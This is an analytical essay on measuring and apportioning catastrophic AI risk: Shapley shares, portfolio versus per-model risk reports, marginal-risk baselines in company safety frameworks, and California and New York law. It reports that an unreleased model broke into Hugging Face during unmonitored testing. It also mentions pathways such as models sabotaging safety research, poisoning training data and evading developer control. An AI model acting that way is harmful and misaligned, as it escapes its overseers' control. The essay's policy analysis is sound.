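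For n developers, let v(S) be the risk that AI would add if only the developers in group S had models, and let s be the number of developers in that group. Developer i's share is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

[(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which the rest of the group arrives first, then developer i, then everyone else. The second is the risk developer i adds to the rest of the group.

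With two independent risks, this makes each developer's share its own probability of causing a catastrophe minus half the probability that both do. Dehez derives this rule and a version for three risks. If one developer has a 30% risk and the other 10%, the chance that both cause a catastrophe is 3%, so their shares are 28.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which sum to the total risk of 37%.

| Case | Added by all the models | Additions in order of release | Shapley share of each | Fall if one withdraws |
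|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent risks of 10% | 27.1 points | 10, 9, 8.1 | 9.03 | 8.1 |
| Three independent risks of 50% | 87.5 points | 50, 25, 12.5 | 29.17 | 12.5 |
| Three perfectly correlated risks of 10% | 10 points | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Three substitutes | 4 points | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Two complements | 4 points | 0, 4 | 2 | 4 |

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends the Shapley value over comparing the world with and without an agent, which he thinks gives misleading answers when several agents are involved. Ferey and Dehez defend it for apportioning legal damages because of four properties that no other rule combines: the shares add up to the whole, a party that never makes a difference pays nothing, parties with equal contributions pay equally, and settling two separate harms together gives the same result as settling them one at a time.

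These properties would make the Shapley value a reasonable basis for dividing a compensation fund or a safety levy among developers, but it is a poor guide to the effect of regulatory action against one of them. For the substitutes, each developer has a share of 1.33 points, but removing one does not lower the risk. For the complements, each has a share of 2 points, but removing one lowers the risk by 4. A regulator deciding whether to order a withdrawal needs the last column of the table. If the order covers several developers, the regulator needs their combined effect, which neither of the last two columns gives.

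The shares do not measure blame either. Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that poison a fish pond, where the first firm's discharge is lethal when combined with either of the others'. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the damage to the first firm and a sixth to each of the other two. Likewise, if an attack requires a capable, well-behaved AI model and either of two weaker models with poor safeguards, the careful developer receives two-thirds of the risk. That share correctly reflects how much the attack depends on the capable model, but many people would put more of the blame on the developers with poor safeguards. A companion paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), argues that a weighted version of the value matches an approach in American law that apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Regulators would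 still have to choose the weights.

To calculate the shares, a regulator also needs a risk estimate for every possible group of developers, or 7 estimates for three developers and 1,023 for ten. A commenter on *An interactive Shapley value explainer* considers this the unrealistic part, since even one such estimate takes a lot of work. Nearly all of the estimates would be for industries that have never existed, such as one with only the second, fifth and ninth developers. If the risks were independent, ten probabilities would be enough for ten developers, but shared technology and interchangeable models make that assumption doubtful. The method also only divides a total, so someone has to estimate the total first.

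Finally, a developer's share can change even when the total risk stays the same. If a fourth company released another substitute model, each developer's share would fall from 1.33 points to 1, although attackers would be no less likely to succeed. The share also depends on whether the regulator counts models or developers. If one developer owns two of the three substitutes, its share of the 4 points is 2.67 when the regulator counts each model separately, but 2 when it counts each developer as one unit.

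## Risk per model and risk from all of a developer's models

The choice between counting models and counting developers also affects how a single company reports its risk. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what safeguards it has. A system card covers one model at the time of its release, while a portfolio report covers all the models a company has in use on a given date, including any that only its own staff can use. The combined risk from a company's models could be worrying even if the system card for every model is reassuring.

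### Adding up twelve releases

Suppose a developer releases twelve models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe while it is in use. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. If the 0.1% instead comes entirely from one shared flaw that would cause a catastrophe through every model or none, the total stays at 0.1%. Each of the twelve system cards would report 0.1% in both cases.

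A shared flaw doesn't always keep the total that low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's training method has a flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, gives each model an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each model's risk is again 0.1% (0.01 × 0.1), but the total risk across twelve models is about 0.72% (0.01 × (1 − 0.9¹²)).

These totals are probabilities of at least one catastrophe. The expected number of models that cause one is 0.012 in all three cases (12 × 0.001), because a shared flaw makes it less likely that at least one model fails but more likely that several fail together. For an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, the relevant figure is the probability. If each failure does separate damage, the expected harm is the same however the risks are correlated. Anthropic defined misalignment risk in August 2026 as expected harm, so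 how much correlation lowers its total depends on whether most of that harm comes from events that can happen only once or from failures that each do separate damage.

One company's models share a great deal. The Next Web reported that a lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters affected 133 million contractor conversations. The fault was not in any one model, so someone assessing the models one at a time would have had to find the same gap again for each filtered model that contractors used.

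Developers also rely on similarity between models as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, argued that earlier models had shown no warning signs of dangerous goals, so the company's development process probably tends to produce models without such goals. This argument weakens as models become less alike, and Anthropic gave it less weight than before because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Similarity would also make it more likely that a flaw testers missed in one model is present in the others.

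### How long and how widely a model is used

A risk figure for one release can't be compared with a yearly figure unless the developer states the period it covers. Suppose every model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month of service. A model that the developer withdraws after three months has a total risk of 0.03%, and one that stays in service for two years has a total risk of 0.24%. Their system cards could be identical, since the developer writes them before it knows how long either model will stay in service.

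If the developer releases one model a month for a year, the total depends on what happens to the old ones.

| Period | Months of service, all models together | Risk in that year |
|---|---|---|
| First year, each model replaces the last | 12 | 0.12% |
| First year, all models stay in service | 78 | 0.78% |
| Second year, no new releases, all twelve still in service | 144 | 1.4% |

Counting risk by release works worst in the last row. The company released nothing that year, so it would report no new risk, even though the yearly risk nearly doubled.

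The table is based on the assumption that every model adds the same exposure, which is often wrong. The right measure of exposure depends on the danger. Accidents depend on how much people use the models, so dividing the same customers among twelve models may add little risk. An attacker needs only one poorly protected model, so an old model with weak safeguards can add risk even if hardly anyone else uses it. The risk of sabotage inside an AI company depends on how much work the models do there and what code, data and computers they can access.

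The scope of a model's use can affect its risk rating. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, only a small set of outside customers had access to it, so Anthropic left out every pathway to harm that depended on external use. It considered six pathways instead of the eight in its February report, dropping sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments. This was reasonable for a limited release, but if Anthropic had then opened the same model to everyone, the rating would no longer have covered all the relevant risk.

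### Reports on a single model

In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic went further than in an ordinary system card by trying to judge the risk that remained after safeguards. It separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In a similar report on Opus 4.6, it had rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

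These ratings show that Anthropic considered the newer model riskier, but not how much risk the two posed together. Suppose "very low" means under 0.1% a year, and the models have independent risks of 0.04% and 0.08%. Each model's risk is very low, but their combined risk is about 0.12%, which is above the limit.

System cards often make narrower comparisons. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found that its later model Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The effect of releasing Mythos 5.1 on the company's total risk depends partly on which model it replaces. Misaligned behaviour should become less common if customers switch from Mythos 5, but may become slightly more common if they switch from Opus 5. If the company keeps all four models in service, the comparison does not measure their combined risk.

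### What a Risk Report has to cover

Anthropic designed its Risk Reports to cover more than one model, and in February 2026 it described the first as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally. But most of the analysis concerned Opus 4.6, its most capable model. Shorter passages covered a version of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests, a model for government customers, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with the company's lighter protections against weapons misuse. Focusing on the leading model avoids a lot of repetition, but it gives a sound estimate of the risk from all of the company's models only if the others add little.

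Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for later reports. The version that took effect on 8 July was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For some models, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis, called an off-cycle update, between reports.

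| Kind of model | In the next Risk Report? | Off-cycle analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| In public use on the coverage date | yes | at release, if significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Internal, with misalignment or automated research risks significantly above those of models in earlier reports | yes | within 30 days of determining that these risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed |
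| Other internal models | optional | no |

Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as significantly riskier. Anthropic decides whether other internal models do. The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

The test for internal models measures a kind of marginal risk, with the company's previously assessed models as the baseline. It would catch a model much more dangerous than its predecessors, but it could miss the combined risk of many similar models. Suppose a public model has a 0.1% risk and the company runs five internal models with independent risks of 0.08% each. The policy may not require the company to cover any of the five, because none is riskier than the public model, but together they add about 0.4 percentage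 points of risk.

Another limitation is that the reports can go out of date. The August report came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap the policy allows. With six months between reports, the latest one could describe a situation seven months old by the time the next appears. Anthropic introduced coverage dates so that it could make the reports more thorough without having to add very recent changes at short notice, which is a real benefit. Outside review adds further delay. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the coverage date, and agreed that the risks were low only for the "July 15th models". It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and when models are that close to a threshold, an assessment can become obsolete within a few months.

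### Models that stay inside the company

The August report described an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. The company told Axios that the model was one of "many different exploratory versions" it trains and evaluates without intending to release. Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

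The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on one overall capability index, or roughly a month's progress, according to thezvi. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The second result is more relevant to the risk of automated research. A company that assessed only its public releases would not have had to publish either result.

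Internal models may also account for most of the misalignment risk. Anthropic judged catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use for the kinds of misalignment it already knew about or thought might appear only in narrow circumstances. This makes sense because many of the pathways it considered involve tampering with safety research or with the training of later models, which a model can do without having any customers.

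Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause limits the public's exposure to new models, but part of the risk continues if staff keep using newer models internally, and outsiders may have no system cards to read. Risk Reports and off-cycle analyses would then become the main public record of the company's most capable models.

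### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly publish safety assessments one model at a time, in system cards and model cards. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b fell short of its "High" capability level, for example, is useful evidence about that model, but a reader can't add up a year of such findings to estimate the company's total risk. Twelve models could each fall short of the threshold and still pose a substantial risk together. The reader would also need to know how long each model stayed in service, which flaws the models might share, and which models the company was running internally.

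METR's Frontier Risk Report for early 2026 partly filled the last of these gaps by covering agents used inside both companies, but its main finding was not about either company's total risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hoped that other companies would also adopt the Risk Reports Anthropic had introduced, and added that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt them, readers could compare one company's portfolio of models with another's, but would still depend on each company to say which internal models belonged in its total.

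### What a portfolio figure leaves out

A list of every model in use on one date omits some of the risk a developer has created, because it leaves out retired models whose effects may continue. Two of the pathways that Anthropic considers, hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data, could cause harm long after the model that introduced them was retired.

Anthropic's February assessment took theft into account, mainly by describing the security controls that protect its models' weights. Suppose the chance of theft is 2% a year, and a stolen model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Theft then contributes 0.02 percentage points to the risk. If someone has already stolen the weights without the company noticing, the true contribution is 1 percentage point, fifty times as much, and retiring the model would not reduce it.

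Other people may also build models from a developer's work by fine-tuning published weights or training on a model's answers. It is unclear whose portfolio these derivative models belong in. The original developer may regard them as someone else's products, while the people who made them may publish no risk assessment. If both count them, anyone who adds the risks of the two portfolios will count the derivative models' risk twice.

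Future models raise a similar difficulty. According to thezvi, the August report covers misalignment risks only from present models but includes the ways they could make later models misaligned. He would have liked projections of the risk from future models as well. The report's boundary is sensible for a report that describes one date, but it complicates comparisons over time. Model 2 generates training data, so it could pass a flaw on to a successor. The expected harm from that flaw would belong in the August total and, once the successor was in use, in a later total too. Someone who added the two totals would count that harm twice.

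## Baselines named in company safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks compare models with a baseline for two purposes. Some comparisons set a capability threshold, so that a model counts as dangerous only if it lets people do much more than they could in the baseline. Others help a company decide whether to relax its safeguards or go ahead with a risky model when its rivals' models are already as dangerous.

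In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these references are implicit, and Amazon's is debatable. They did not list xAI, which had also published a framework. Only Anthropic and OpenAI justified the comparison, and no company explained how it would assess a rival's model.

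| Company | Version and date | Baseline | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | the best AI models of 2023 | threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | none stated |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | other developers' systems | justifying a decision to go ahead | four extra analyses if industry-wide risk is high, and approval by the board and a trust if the comparison plays a major role |
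| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | tools available in 2021 | "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons | none stated |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | a rival's model with weaker safeguards | relaxing safeguards | no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | public models with weaker security | relaxing security | capabilities not meaningfully different from those models' |
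| Meta | first version, February 2025 | the world without "this particular model" | "critical" threshold | the harmful scenario would not occur without the model |
| Microsoft | first version, February 2025 | current tools and information, including open-weight models | deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | none stated |
| Amazon | first version, February 2025 | public research and existing tools, such as internet search | thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks | the uplift must be "material" |
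| xAI | published by October 2025 | no competitor baseline that Williams and colleagues identified | – | – |

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe the versions that Williams and colleagues surveyed, which those companies may have revised since.

### Anthropic's exception for rivals, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has rewritten its rule about competitors twice. Its first policy, in September 2023, listed the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

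Anthropic allowed one narrow exception. It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governmental authorities.

In October 2024, Anthropic greatly widened the exception. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. Instead, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the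 US government to regulate.

The clause also let Anthropic count a model that did not exist yet, if a rival was on track to build it. Koessler and colleagues worry most about this kind of baseline, because two companies can each point to the other's plans.

Anthropic kept the clause in its May 2025 revision, in which it also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy therefore combined an absolute limit with an exception based on marginal risk. If a rival had passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic could have exceeded the limit without breaking its own rules.

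### How Anthropic can rely on marginal risk now

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped both the absolute limit and the exception, arguing that total risk depends on what many developers do. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. If its safeguards fall short of the recommendations, it can go ahead without an exception but has to justify the decision in a Risk Report.

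The change did not loosen every rule. For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic's own plan is to keep its protections at least as robust as they are now, whereas the 2024 clause would have let it lower them in response to a rival.

The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It requires every Risk Report to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the company adds relatively little to the total risk from all developers' models. This commitment applies whether or not Anthropic uses marginal risk to defend a decision.

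Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then address four more subjects:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows
- how those comparisons affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
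- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage suitable regulation.

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and inform the board afterwards. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, must both explicitly approve the report.

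This procedure is more demanding than the 2024 clause, which required a public acknowledgement and lobbying but no analysis of competitors. It still leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Anthropic does not define a "high" risk or a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval would no longer be enough on its own, but the officer also interprets the policy. If Anthropic judged the industry-wide risk to be moderate, it could use a marginal argument without writing any of the four analyses. The "low" and "very low" ratings in its February 2026 report would not have triggered them.

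The four analyses also do not have to estimate the marginal risk. Anthropic could describe its competitors in detail without saying whether its own systems account for a tenth of the industry's risk or half of it.

Relying on marginal risk does not automatically trigger an external review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that have passed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases.

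Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of the risk from a rival's systems may be avoidable, particularly if the rival is responding to Anthropic. Suppose rivals pose a risk of 0.9%, of which 0.3 points come from models they built to keep up with Anthropic's. Only the other 0.6 points are unavoidable for Anthropic. If Anthropic's own models bring the total to 1.2%, its marginal risk is 0.3 points measured against the risk rivals actually pose, and 0.6 points measured against the risk they would have posed if they had not built models to keep up with Anthropic's.

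### Rivals as a reason to be stricter

Anthropic also uses comparisons with rivals to raise its own standards, in an appendix to the policy that covers three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a model past its automated research threshold, and no competitor is close | require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
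| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor is careful. If four rivals have strong safeguards and a fifth does not, Anthropic has no fixed duty to match the four. It might still have to adopt an individual safeguard under the last row, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But the fixed commitment depends on the least careful competitor, and using competitors as a reason to relax safeguards has the same weakness.

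### Fixed dates in Anthropic's thresholds

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline therefore does not include rivals' current models.

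Because that date is fixed, a rival's release cannot stop Anthropic's model from crossing the threshold. If both companies' models can replace the specialist, both count as dangerous, even though each adds little risk beyond the other. Anthropic can compare its model with rivals' models only later, when it defends the decision to go ahead, and by then readers will know that the model has crossed the threshold. This is better than comparing with rivals at both stages, which could let a small marginal risk hide the capability.

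Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a different baseline, which the company clarified in July 2026. AI crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

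Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, because there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. For example, suppose that capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and still do, but would now improve by only 4 without AI's help. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the pace is no faster than in the past.

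That choice suits a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but with it Anthropic could correctly report no acceleration while AI was doing most of the research. Measuring how much AI contributes to research requires a comparison with the 4 points, which nobody can observe directly.

### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not compare the company with its competitors. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added a section on marginal risk. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of danger, but only if it

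- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the industry, but it does not set a minimum. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 80%, OpenAI could go down to 85% and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 60%, OpenAI could go down to 65%. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this.

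The public acknowledgement may be a stronger deterrent than it seems. Williams and colleagues think the case for holding a company liable may be particularly strong if it recognises a risk, installs safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. An announcement under OpenAI's rule would document all these steps, so OpenAI's lawyers might advise against using the rule.

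"Rigorously confirm" is also a demanding standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If OpenAI can misjudge a model it has full access to, it may struggle to confirm what a rival's model can do.

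Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". It assesses this by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence about their safeguards. The three conditions for adjusting safeguards do not apply to this review. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker protection because of a rival's model, and outsiders might never learn that the comparison had affected the decision.

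OpenAI, like Anthropic, defines its capability thresholds relative to fixed dates. A model has "High" biological or chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI that improves AI, OpenAI compares its researchers' output and speed with those of 2024. The 2021 baseline predates the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, whereas the baseline in Anthropic's footnote includes them. The difference is probably small for biological weapons, since OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found at most a mild benefit, but it could be larger for programming.

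### Whether OpenAI's 2025 rule still stands

OpenAI appears not to have replaced the April 2025 conditions, but it intends to revise the framework that contains them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

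The old thresholds remained in use after that announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the "Critical" threshold. The rule on relaxing safeguards covers "Critical" capabilities as well as "High" ones, so if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker protections before the rewrite was finished, OpenAI could in principle use the rule to relax Astra's safeguards.

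### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, which made every safeguard potentially conditional. It removed that sentence in September 2025, narrowing its reference to competitors.

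The September version still lets Google DeepMind adjust its recommended security levels in some cases, such as when a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, or when the benefits of releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. Comparing a model with others is relatively easy to defend for security, because someone who wants to steal a model's weights can choose an easier target. But the argument depends on the other models staying available and poorly protected. If their developers improved security a year later, Google DeepMind's model might become the easier target.

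Microsoft makes the comparison earlier, when it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability at all. As one part of a broader assessment, it considers the "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. This comparison may not settle the outcome, but if it does, a model that merely equals the best open model may never count as dangerous. Microsoft would then have no safeguard to relax, so it would have no change to announce.

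Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond what people can already get from public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Williams and colleagues say that the existing tools might include other AI models. The search example suggests a no-AI baseline, but chatbots are also existing tools, and search engines now show AI summaries. Two Amazon employees could therefore apply the same wording faithfully and reach very different answers.

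### Meta's "this particular model" test

Meta's 2025 test was the narrowest of the six. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model met the "critical" threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test.

The test is narrow because it requires the model to be necessary, not just helpful. Read literally, it would not cover a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 20%, because the attack could have happened without the model. OpenAI's threshold would probably cover such a model, since it requires only meaningful assistance.

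Meta's wording also excludes close substitutes, because an attacker can do without any one of them. The first of three equally dangerous models might have met the test when it was released, if no other model made the attack possible, and then stopped meeting it when the second came out. The test works better for complements, because the attack requires each of them, so each can be critical.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly influenced its criteria for which dangers to track most closely. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with existing tools. But OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of existing tools and excludes frontier AI from the comparison. A second dangerous model would therefore still pose a net new risk under OpenAI's criterion, though it could fail Meta's.

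Meta considered a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold. Williams and colleagues warn that this might lead Meta to release models with fewer safeguards, and that companies that measure themselves against Meta's models could then weaken their own safeguards.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose the yearly chance that a novice causes a deadly outbreak would be 0.10% with only the tools of 2021, is 0.36% with everything now available, including open-weight models, and would rise to 0.40% with a new model. None of these frameworks requires a probability estimate, but the baselines in three of them would give the following results.

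| Framework | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" threshold | tools of 2021 (0.10%) | adds 0.30 points |
| Microsoft, capability assessment | current tools and open-weight models (0.36%) | adds 0.04 points |
| Meta, "critical" threshold | the world without this model (0.36%) | not critical, because an outbreak could happen without it |

The same model looks seven and a half times as dangerous under OpenAI's baseline as under Microsoft's. Meta's baseline is the same as Microsoft's in this case, but Meta would have no figure to report and could say only that the model is below the threshold.

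The order of release also changes the results. If a rival had published the weights of an equivalent model a week earlier, the chance would already be 0.40%. The new model would then add nothing under Microsoft's baseline but would still add 0.30 percentage points under OpenAI's.

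## Baselines named in laws and codes

A baseline in a law applies to every developer the law covers, whereas a company can revise the baseline in its own framework. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on catastrophic or "systemic" risk from advanced AI models. None of these rules uses the term "marginal risk", so readers have to infer the baseline from definitions and exemptions.

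### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Center for AI Safety noted in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that California would become the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk if the governor signed the bill. He signed it in September 2025.

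Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a very serious incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
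- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set how severe the harm must be, not how likely. If one company considers a 0.1% yearly chance material and another does not, the text gives no way to decide which is right.

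"Materially contribute" seems easier to satisfy than the but-for test. None of the three substitute models in the earlier example is a but-for cause of an attack. But if an attacker got expert-level help from the first model, that model contributed to the attack even if the other two would have given the same help. On this reading, a developer cannot exclude a risk from the definition by arguing that a rival's model would have given the same help. However, the law does not define the phrase, and a court could read it more narrowly.

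A related exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. If an attack needs two complementary models, both probably contribute materially, so neither developer could rely on the exclusion.

### The exclusion for public information

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from "a source other than a foundation model". Defenders of open models made a similar argument in 2023, that much dangerous information was already on the internet. SB 53's baseline leaves out almost all chatbots, including old and open-weight ones, because the law defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability, with no minimum size.

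| Where else people could get the model's answer | Would the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| A published textbook | yes |
| A rival's open-weight model | no |
| Forty papers, from which the model assembled one set of instructions | probably not, because the form is different |
| A web page that someone wrote with a chatbot | probably, on a literal reading |

For information that a model provides, the baseline is therefore close to a world without AI. A developer can point to libraries and websites as existing sources of the information, but not to competitors' models. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally knowledgeable model, the developer still has to consider the same risk.

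It is not exactly a no-AI baseline, though. The exclusion has no fixed date, unlike OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, so the baseline grows as people put more information online. Some of that information may come from AI, as the last row of the table suggests. Specialised software that uses machine learning can also be an alternative source, as long as it is not a foundation model.

The exclusion also covers accessible information that few people would have found on their own. Suppose a dangerous method appears only in an obscure public thesis. Of 100 people who want it, 5 would find it by searching, but 60 would get it if they could ask a model. Against a no-AI baseline, the model helps 55 more people get the method. Under SB 53, the developer could disregard all 60 if the model's answer was substantially similar to the thesis. The law is therefore more lenient than a no-AI baseline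 for information that is public but hard to find.

The law has no such exclusion for a model's actions. If a model breaks into a power company's network without human oversight, its developer cannot claim the exclusion, even if the technique was in a textbook.

### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As introduced, the bill defined a capability as hazardous if it enabled certain grave harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The final version replaced this explicit comparison with a test of whether a model "caused or materially enabled" a harm, and excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model.

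Covered models under SB 1047 were only the largest and most expensive ones, so a developer could have cited a smaller AI model as an alternative source of the same information. SB 53 rules this out by referring to foundation models of any size.

New York's governor signed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. After negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, she signed it in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

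The amendment aligned New York's definition with California's, including "materially contribute" and the exclusion for public information. The earlier bill used a narrower test of causation, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A model that made a very unlikely attack somewhat more likely might not have met that test, because the attack would still have been improbable.

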